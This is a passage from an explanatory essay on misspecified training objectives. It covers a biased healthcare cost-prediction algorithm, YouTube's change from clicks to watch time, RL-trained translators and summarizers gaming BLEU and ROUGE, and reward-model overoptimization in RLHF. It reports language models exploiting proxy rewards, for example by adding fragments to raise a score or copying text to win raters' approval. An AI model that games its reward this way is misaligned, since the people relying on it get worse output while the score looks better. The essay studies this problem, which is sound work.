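The two vocabularies have begun to merge in work that combines the two kinds of training. A reward model that learns to score long or neatly formatted answers higher has learned a shortcut, and a policy trained against it can exploit that shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) describes this sequence, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking as shortcut learning in the reward model. AI safety researchers also use plain classifiers as test cases. In one of its experiments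 on misaligned models, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used restaurant reviews selected so that every review mentioning the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative, and the model learned to classify reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance.

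## Medical costs and video clicks as stand-in targets

The X-ray classifiers learned to recognize the hospital, but their labels described the disease that doctors wanted to find. Designers can also choose a label that describes something other than what users want to know, and a model may then predict that label accurately wherever it is used and still give the wrong answer. This happened in a program that selected US patients for extra medical help and in YouTube's early recommendations.

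### Predicting cost to find need

Many US health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This care is expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. A news report in the AI Incident Database names the product's developer as Optum.

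The model uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of their care the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether the program would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, then compared Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends on how often people see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood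 pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The model had predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 the following year and White patients' care cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. As long as this difference in spending exists, an accurate prediction of cost will understate Black patients' needs.

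To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match this result exactly, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the model had produced its scores.

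A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different label could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. In the table, "avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the figures describe the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
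|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model was reasonably good at predicting the other two labels. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

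### A wrong label in a sound model

This is a clearer case of objective misspecification than the pneumonia network. The data covered the right patients and the loss penalized bad predictions sensibly, but the label was the cost of care, while the program's users wanted to know how much care patients needed. More records from the same health system would have made the model better at predicting cost but no better at predicting need.

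Health systems run these programs partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target. But they cite evidence that the programs do not lower costs overall and mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in the hospital. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better label even for a health system that cared only about money. The model trained on avoidable cost also selected a larger share of Black patients.

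The usual tests could not expose the flaw because they used the same label. The Society of Actuaries, for example, ranked ten widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illnesses within each score band. An individual doctor sees too few patients to notice that equal scores mean different things for different groups.

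Outside researchers can rarely study such a product because its developer usually keeps the model and training data private. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a badly measured target is harder to detect than other kinds. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth recommends describing the ideal target before working with the data. Designers can then compare the available labels with that description.

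### From clicks to watch time

Engineers at YouTube had themselves found a bad target earlier. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) explained that it had changed how it suggested videos. The old system was designed to increase views, which favored videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. The post's example was "Cleavage thumbnails", preview pictures that tempt people to click.

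Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, gave a fuller account in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). By 2011 the company had learned that a click did not mean someone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on one promising title after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, and each click would count as a view.

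YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and extended the change to search later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%. In Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*, Goodrow recalls this as a scary moment, because the whole company had been working to increase views and was now deliberately lowering them.

These are the company's own accounts, and its motives were mixed. In the 2012 post, YouTube also said that more viewing would bring in more revenue and that households spent far more time watching television than YouTube. The change to watch time suited both the business and the viewers, so it does not show what YouTube would have chosen if their interests had conflicted.

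In machine-learning terms, the change was a new label. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper about the later system, describes a model that learns from videos people clicked and videos they saw but ignored. Each click is weighted by the time the person then spent watching. Suppose YouTube shows an honest video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of viewing. The clicks have a total weight of 20 × 300 = 6,000, and the 980 ignored showings count as 1 each. The model learns the ratio of the two, 6.1, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds watched per showing. A misleading video that gets 100 clicks of 10 seconds each has a ratio of 1,000 to 900, or 1.1. It gets five times as many clicks as the honest video, but ranks below it on expected watch time, where the honest video scores more than five times as high.

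### What watch time misses

The use of watch time spread beyond YouTube. *Beyond Views* (2017) describes it as the central metric for recommendations at both YouTube and Facebook. Watch time is a better proxy than clicks for whether people liked a video, but later studies found large gaps between how long people watched and how much they liked what they saw.

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than two million ratings that users of a commercial platform gave to items they had watched, read or listened to. Users who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But users who had finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings, so time spent was a poor guide to any one user's satisfaction.

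A video's length adds another error. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) assumes that viewers stop when the next second is no longer worth the effort. A ten-second video may end before either an enthusiastic or a mildly curious viewer reaches that point, in which case their recorded watch times are identical.

YouTube came to a similar conclusion. Goodrow writes that "not all watchtime is equal", because people sometimes regret the hours they spend. The company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, and checks it against real answers held out of the training data. This model resembles a reward model and has a similar weakness, because the check covers only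 people who answer surveys, about videos that the system already shows them.

Satisfaction was also an imperfect target. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube would still rather not recommend it. The company therefore uses separate models, trained on human evaluators' judgments, to demote such videos regardless of their other scores. YouTube now gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of its two goals, which is closer to what it intends but much harder to measure than clicks.

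The proxies do not always conflict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) added survey answers to the training of a ranking model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The company surveys viewers on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% respond, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In a week-long test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. However, the survey appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who click and leave at once.

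YouTube similarly reports that showing less tabloid-style content raised total watch time by 0.5% over about ten weeks. A system that was actually maximizing watch time would have made this change on its own. Some of what looks like a flaw in the target may therefore have been the system's failure to maximize watch time over the long run.

### Acting on the highest predictions

The cost model and YouTube's ranking model only make predictions, without trying actions to see which ones get more reward. But the hospital and the website act on the highest predictions, and this selection creates some of the optimization pressure found in RL.

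A modest error in scores can greatly affect who qualifies for a program, especially when the program has few places. Suppose medical need follows the same bell curve in two groups, but one group's scores are too low by 0.3 standard deviations. If the cutoff is the other group's median, members of the underscored group are about 24% less likely to qualify than members of the other group. If the cutoff admits only the top 3% of the other group, members of the underscored group are about 51% less likely to qualify.

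The effect is stronger when a few candidates have unusually misleading scores. Suppose 1,000 videos compete for ten places on a page, and ten of them have misleading thumbnails. People click on the honest videos between 1% and 10% of the time and on the misleading ones 12% of the time. If a model predicts these rates perfectly and the page shows the ten videos with the highest rates, all ten will be misleading, although such videos make up only 1% of the candidates. Unlike in the earlier example of 1,000 outcomes, every prediction is correct, and the harm comes from choosing by clicks.

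This pressure is limited because the hospital chose from a fixed group of patients, who could hardly change their illnesses to get a better score. Selection alone can only find the worst errors among existing candidates, while an RL policy can discover behavior that nobody has tried before.

People keep adding new videos for a video website to rank. The 2012 post reported that some creators were already shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, because it was measuring how much a video added to a whole viewing session. These creators had misjudged the objective, but they were still searching for ways to raise their scores. The process is rather like an evolutionary algorithm, in which creators supply the variations and the ranking determines which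 ones spread. The videos that the ranking system promotes also generate much of the data for training the next model, so the distribution of examples is no longer independent of the model.

Some recommendation systems use RL, including the one that Christakopoulou and colleagues built. They reported that most research on such systems took the reward as given, often assuming that people valued whatever they spent time on, and that the dangers of a misspecified reward had received little attention. They wrote this nine years after YouTube had changed its target. Even researchers who worked on RL for recommendations could inherit an objective without questioning it, like those who test algorithms on Atari.

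YouTube's engineers, on the other hand, had recognized a misspecified target by 2011, five years before OpenAI wrote about its boat. Late recognition was therefore more typical of researchers who compared models on fixed datasets and did not have to handle the results of acting on the predictions than of supervised learning in general.

Using predictions to make choices was not enough for people to notice the problem, though, since the cost model's makers did that too. YouTube could compare clicks with how long people stayed, and the two plainly disagreed. The cost model's developer also had a second measurement in its own data, the number of chronic conditions, which it counted after outside researchers raised the problem. Until then, the model had predicted cost accurately, which was what the industry tested.

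## Translation and summarization systems trained on their own scores

When YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, its model still learned from records of what people had done. Translation and summarization researchers had been training neural networks to predict the next word in human-written text and grading the results with automatic scores. Between 2015 and 2017, they made a larger change than YouTube's by using RL to train the same networks, on the same data, to raise those scores. These studies are the closest thing to a natural experiment on why RL researchers met misspecified rewards first, because the people, data and networks stayed the same within each study while the objective changed.

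### Counting shared words

BLEU, the usual score for translations, and ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, count the words and phrases that a system's text shares with a reference text that a person wrote for the same input. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the summary scores, and in a talk that year Lin illustrated them with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" matches three of the reference's four words and one of its three pairs of neighboring words, "the gunman". The sentence "the gunman kill police" matches the same words and the same pair, so counting words and pairs gives it the same score, although it reverses who killed whom.

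BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of the system's words and phrases that appear in the reference. A system could get perfect precision by writing only "the gunman", so when the system's text is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies its score by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the system's text. If the system writes two words and the reference has four, the multiplier is about 0.37. Papineni (2002), one of BLEU's designers, wrote that this penalty "prevents cheating".

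ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference that appears in the system's text. Extra words never lower recall, so researchers often combine it with precision. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-L scores "police kill the gunman" (three words in order) higher than "the gunman kill police" (two).

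### Known weaknesses

Researchers knew that these scores were crude long before they trained neural networks on them. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn took a clumsy machine translation about a prisoner boarding a plane and cut it wherever two neighboring words did not appear together in any reference translation. They could rearrange the pieces in at least 40,320 ways without lowering the BLEU score, and one of the results began "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm".

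In a 2005 US government test of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one of seven entries first, but its score on the automatic metric BLEU placed it sixth. English speakers had helped to produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic systems of the same type, and their BLEU scores closely matched the judges' ratings of how much meaning each translation kept. BLEU was thus a reasonable guide when the systems being compared were similar.

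By then researchers were using BLEU to tune translation systems as well as to test them. They had tuned systems to raise the score since 2003, and Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) later described training on BLEU as common. Callison-Burch and colleagues doubted that a higher BLEU score guaranteed a better translation, but they listed such tuning among BLEU's appropriate uses until someone proposed a better metric. These positions were more consistent than they sound, because the systems of the time assembled translations from phrases found in human translations, and tuning changed only the weight they gave to each of a set of clues when choosing among candidates. Tuning therefore had little room to find strange text with a high score.

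### Training on the test score

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for going beyond word prediction. First, a network trained this way learns to predict the next word from a correct, human-written beginning. In use it has to continue from its own words, so one mistake can lead to more, a problem they call exposure bias. Second, researchers trained the network one word at a time but judged it by the BLEU or ROUGE score of the whole text.

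The usual way of training a network can't raise BLEU directly. It works by finding which small changes to the network's weights would improve the objective, but most small changes don't alter any of the words the network produces, so the score stays the same. RL can train the network using only the score of the finished text. It treats the network as the policy, each word the network chooses as an action, and the score as the reward.

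However, Ranzato and colleagues never got RL to work from a random start, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word texts, almost all of them worthless. They instead began with a network that could already predict words, used RL for the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extended it to the whole text. On translations between German and English, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

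For a task that involved writing headlines for news stories, they trained on each score in turn and measured both.

| Training objective | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Ranzato and colleagues concluded that researchers should train on the score they use for testing. But the middle row also allows a less favorable interpretation, because training on ROUGE-2 made the headlines worse by BLEU, another common measure of overlap with the same references. One likely cause is length, since ROUGE-2 here measured recall, which extra words cannot lower, while BLEU penalizes words that don't match. Only readers could have settled which score better reflected the headlines' quality, and the study reports no human ratings.

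### Google's translator

A year later, Google did ask readers to judge its translations. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained networks by word prediction until they stopped improving, then continued with RL. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a similar score, the lower of precision and recall. For English to French, RL raised the average BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, the score rose by about 0.4 on the data used to monitor training but fell slightly on the final test, from 24.67 to 24.60.

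The researchers then combined eight French networks of each kind and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

| English-to-French translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Networks before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Networks after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the ratings did not rise. The sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

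A rough calculation helps to weigh the first two. Between the phrase-based system and the networks before RL, the human rating rose by about 0.18 for each BLEU point. At that rate, the extra 0.81 points from RL should have added about 0.14. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the average difference over 500 sentences has a margin of error of about 0.09. The test would then probably have detected a gain of 0.14, though it could easily have missed a gain half that size. The estimate of 0.14 is loose because it relies on comparing different types of system by BLEU, which Callison-Burch and colleagues had warned is a poor guide for that purpose.

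Google could also get some of the BLEU gain without RL, by adjusting for length and for omitted parts of the original when choosing among candidate translations. On the monitoring data, these adjustments raised BLEU by 1.1 points before RL but by only about 0.2 afterward. Wu and colleagues think RL had already taught the networks to cover the whole sentence.

The translations did not improve, but they did not get noticeably worse either, so this failure was much milder than a boat circling in a lagoon. Still, Wu and colleagues wrote that the result cast doubt on whether RL improved translations or only BLEU, and they left RL out of their experiments on Google's own production data. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) later reported that RL had produced gains in isolated experiments but had difficulty improving on stronger systems.

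### Summaries that trail off

The clearest failure came from summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles in three ways: by word prediction, by RL with ROUGE-L as the reward, and by both together. For RL, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most likely word and one by sampling words according to their probabilities. If the sampled summary scored higher than the other, training made its words more likely. If it scored lower, training made them less likely.

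Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained with RL alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but human raters scored its summaries lowest on both measures. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before a race in Bahrain, opened with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then broke into fragments, ending "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the summary from the model trained on word prediction. Short,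 broken sentences near the end were the most common fault in the RL summaries.

Simple arithmetic suggests why adding stray words can raise a summary's score. Suppose a summary of 40 words shares 20 with a reference of 50. The usual combination of precision and recall is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both texts, which gives 40/90, or 44.4%. One more word raises this to 46.2% if it matches and lowers it to 44.0% if it doesn't. Adding any word with more than a 22% chance of matching therefore raises the score on average. An "in" or an "and" may well have that chance, even if it isn't part of a sentence.

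When Paulus and colleagues tried another version of ROUGE, ROUGE-2, as the reward, the summaries had a different fault. They almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### Staying close to human text

Paulus and colleagues had expected something of the kind. They noted that a system could "game" scores like ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant, and they built the third model to prevent this. If L_RL is the loss from RL, which falls as ROUGE rises, and L_words is the ordinary loss from word prediction, the model minimized

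L = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_words

with γ = 0.9984. The tiny weight on word prediction, 0.0016, understates its influence, because γ also compensates for a difference in size between the two losses.

In word prediction, the loss for each word of the human text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If a model gives a 50% probability to ending a summary where the human writer ended it, the loss at that point is 0.69. If RL pushes the model toward adding fragments and that probability falls to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6, and at 0.01% it reaches 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, while a ROUGE score cannot exceed 100%. The model can still move toward higher scores, but its loss grows as it treats normal human writing as less likely. Mixing word prediction with RL therefore keeps the search near human text, where it reaches fewer of the odd texts that ROUGE overrates. This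 reduces the gaming, even though the flaw in ROUGE remains.

The remedy improved readability but lowered ROUGE somewhat, and it did little to ensure that a summary was true. The mixed model's summary of the Button article is fluent at first glance, but it calls Button somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races are unrelated to Button, who never started in Bahrain. ROUGE does not measure factual accuracy, and likely-sounding words can be false. The model trained only on word prediction also made things up, placing Button in Azerbaijan.

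Wu and colleagues also included word prediction in Google's objective to keep training stable, which may be one reason their translations did not get worse under RL. But human ratings did not rise with BLEU, so adding word prediction can prevent damage without ensuring that a higher score means a better text. Researchers later used a similar restraint when they trained language models on rewards learned from human judgments.

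### Other differences between the training runs

Paulus and colleagues changed more than the objective. They started RL from the finished word-prediction model, so the RL model had more training in total, and they used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-tenth as large. Either difference could in principle have affected readability. But the mixed model had the same starting point and learning rate as the RL model, and readers preferred it to both of the others. The drop from 7.04 for the mixed model to 4.18 for RL alone is therefore the best evidence in these studies that training on the score alone damaged the text.

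Google's comparison is less clean because Wu and colleagues used dropout during word prediction but, for technical reasons, not during RL. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on details of its training data. Some of the change in BLEU could have come from further training without dropout.

The reward may not have caused the gains at all. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward and raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation the same reward, the score rose to 30.72. A constant reward makes whatever the system writes more likely. The system most often writes the words it already assigns the highest probability, so those words become more likely still. Choshen and colleagues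 suspect that this effect accounts for much of the improvement.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce this. In their experiments, a constant reward raised BLEU only from 34.12 to 34.13, and the best informative reward reached 34.68. They argue that the system had little left to learn because it had already trained on the same data. When they took a system trained on other text and adapted it to a collection of talks, a constant reward gave no improvement, while an informative one raised BLEU from 20.35 to as much as 27.08. So the reward can matter, at least for BLEU. Neither study asked people to rate the translations.

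Sharpening is also a poor explanation for the broken summaries. Paulus and colleagues rewarded each sampled summary by the difference between its score and that of the most likely one. If every summary had earned the same score, this difference would always have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from RL. Google similarly subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations, so both systems could learn from RL only through differences in the score.

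The experiment cannot separate two of the causes proposed for the early trouble in RL. When researchers switched from word prediction to RL, they made a human-designed formula the target and also began training the network on text it had produced itself. Researchers had tuned older translation systems on the same formula, BLEU, with a much narrower search, and Callison-Burch and colleagues considered this tuning acceptable. This fits the idea that a flawed score does more damage when the system can explore widely, but the older systems differed in too many other ways for a fair test.

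### A weak metric or a wrong objective

Ranzato and colleagues thought word prediction was a faulty objective. Wu and colleagues agreed, writing that its main problem was that it did not reflect what BLEU measures. By that standard, training on BLEU corrected a mismatch. After the human ratings came in, Wu and colleagues said the fault might be a mismatch between BLEU "as a metric" and the quality that people perceive.

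Paulus and colleagues came closer to describing a misspecified objective when they concluded that optimizing a single score such as ROUGE can harm a model, and that ROUGE "should not be the only metric to optimize" for long summaries. None of the three papers used the terms "reward hacking" or "misspecified reward". Researchers in their field had criticized its metrics for more than a decade and already had their own terms for the problem, much as researchers who used reward shaping spoke of "bugs".

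These researchers from a supervised background ran into the problem soon after they began to optimize scores, as one would expect if the difference lay in the method of training. While a network learned by word prediction, ROUGE gave a partly independent check on its work. Once ROUGE became the reward, a high score showed mainly that training had raised it, so someone had to read the summaries to notice the problem. Even then, the habit of reporting the score persisted. The abstract by Paulus and colleagues gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and adds that human evaluation found "higher quality summaries", but it was the mixed model that readers praised, and they liked the model with the 41.16 score least.

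## Language models trained on approval and on tests

Google could leave RL out of its translator because word prediction already produced good translations. Developers of general-purpose language models also wanted true and useful answers, and word prediction doesn't directly train for either. From 2019 onward, researchers trained these models to raise predicted human approval, and developers later added automatic checks such as tests of computer code. As the training changed, language-model researchers ran into misspecified objectives more often.

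### False answers that fit the training text

A model trained to predict the next word learns to write what people write, including things that aren't true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. One question asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful.

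Lin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failures to learn. When they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, its output was 14,812 instead of 152,643. The training objective did not favor that answer, and a better predictor would make fewer such mistakes. But the superstition about mirrors is common in the training text, so a better predictor may repeat it more often. Lin and colleagues call a false answer of this second kind an "imitative falsehood". It is a case of objective misspecification in supervised learning, with no handwritten reward.

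Suppose 60% of the texts that answer the mirror question mention bad luck and 40% say only that the glass breaks. If the model gives bad luck a probability p, its average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6, so a perfect predictor gives some weight to both answers. But if it always writes the most likely answer, it repeats the superstition every time. Lin and colleagues tested their models in a similar way, taking the most likely word at each step.

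The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Because "No comment" counted as truthful, Lin and colleagues also measured how often answers were both true and informative. The rate was 21% for the model and 87% for the person. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one model family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

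Small models did better partly because their answers contained little information. Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model. But larger models in other families also did worse than smaller ones, including on a multiple-choice version where non-answers weren't possible. On ordinary trivia questions worded in the same way, larger models did better.

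Performance on most language tasks had improved with model size, so researchers could reasonably respond to an error with more data or a bigger model. That works for errors in multiplication, but for imitative falsehoods, which models learn by imitating web text, Lin and colleagues thought it more promising to use a different training objective.

### Summaries that raters could check quickly

OpenAI researchers had already started doing this. Clark and Amodei's post about the boat had suggested learning from people's judgments, and Amodei was an author of OpenAI's first two studies of summaries trained this way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed paid raters four texts at a time and asked them to choose the best. They trained a reward model to predict the choices, then used RL to train GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to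 maximize

R = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the article, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The trained model writes y with probability π(y|x), and the original model with probability ρ(y|x). The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the original. If the original had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a summary and the trained model has a one-in-ten chance, the logarithm is 11.5. With β = 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty is 1.15, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores for the original model's text. When they removed the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

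Just 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model to write in a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters liked its summaries slightly less than those of a program that copied the first three sentences.

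Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. A rater can quickly check that a sentence appears in the article, but has to read carefully to judge a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues concluded there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the raters had evaluated. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

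The copied summaries were more often accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate from the model that copied, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to reproduce human summaries. The raters were therefore rewarding a useful quality, although the researchers had wanted a system that could also summarize in its own words.

The final test used raters from the same company, so it shared the flaw in the reward, just as the X-ray researchers' test images shared the hospitals' quirks. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this and found the flaw by counting copied sentences. Another flaw was visible just from reading the output. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only that kind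 of text. The raters read the output throughout training but could not stop the run, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered the problem only after training had ended.

### The curve that turns down

The same group tried again and supervised the raters more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed training and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of choices between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

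Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred summaries from a model trained on raters' judgments to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to predict the words of human summaries. Longer summaries explained some of the gain, but not most of it. According to the paper, word prediction does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains a model to imitate poor human summaries as well as good ones.

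To find out how far they could trust a reward model, the researchers trained several policies against an early version, with different penalties for diverging from the original model. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores and the raters' preferences moved in opposite directions. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap score that had produced broken summaries in 2017, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. ROUGE also agreed with raters less often as the writing improved, about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models but only about 50%, no better than chance, on those from the model trained on human judgments.

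Measuring this curve precisely would have taken a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

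They did this with RL and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

Let KL be the average of the logarithm in Ziegler and colleagues' penalty, taken over the answers that the optimized system gives, and let d be its square root. The gold score, starting from zero, closely followed these formulas:

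Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The first term is the gain from optimizing, and the second is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

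Best-of-n moves away from the original model very slowly as n grows, because its KL is only ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 100, where KL is about 3.6. By the formula, the whole gain disappears at four times that KL, which would require choosing among about five million answers. RL can go much farther because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. But RL also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n in these experiments, so it isn't simply the more harmful method.

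The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy's errors were not just ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is P = X + Z, where X is the true score, Z is independent noise, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The expected true score of an answer is then

P · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. Optimization becomes less efficient, but the true score never turns down. A decline requires noise with a less convenient distribution or errors that the optimizer can seek out. The experiments with a faulty arithmetic checker showed a similar contrast between random and patterned errors.

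Proxies trained on more judgments led to higher gold scores. Larger policies didn't exploit the proxy more than smaller ones, unlike in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations. The penalty mainly stopped the policy sooner and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. Because the gold standard is itself a model, the experiment measures departures from its judgments rather than from people's. Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings are better evidence that the turn is real, although they provide far fewer points on the curve.

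### Over-optimization without reinforcement learning

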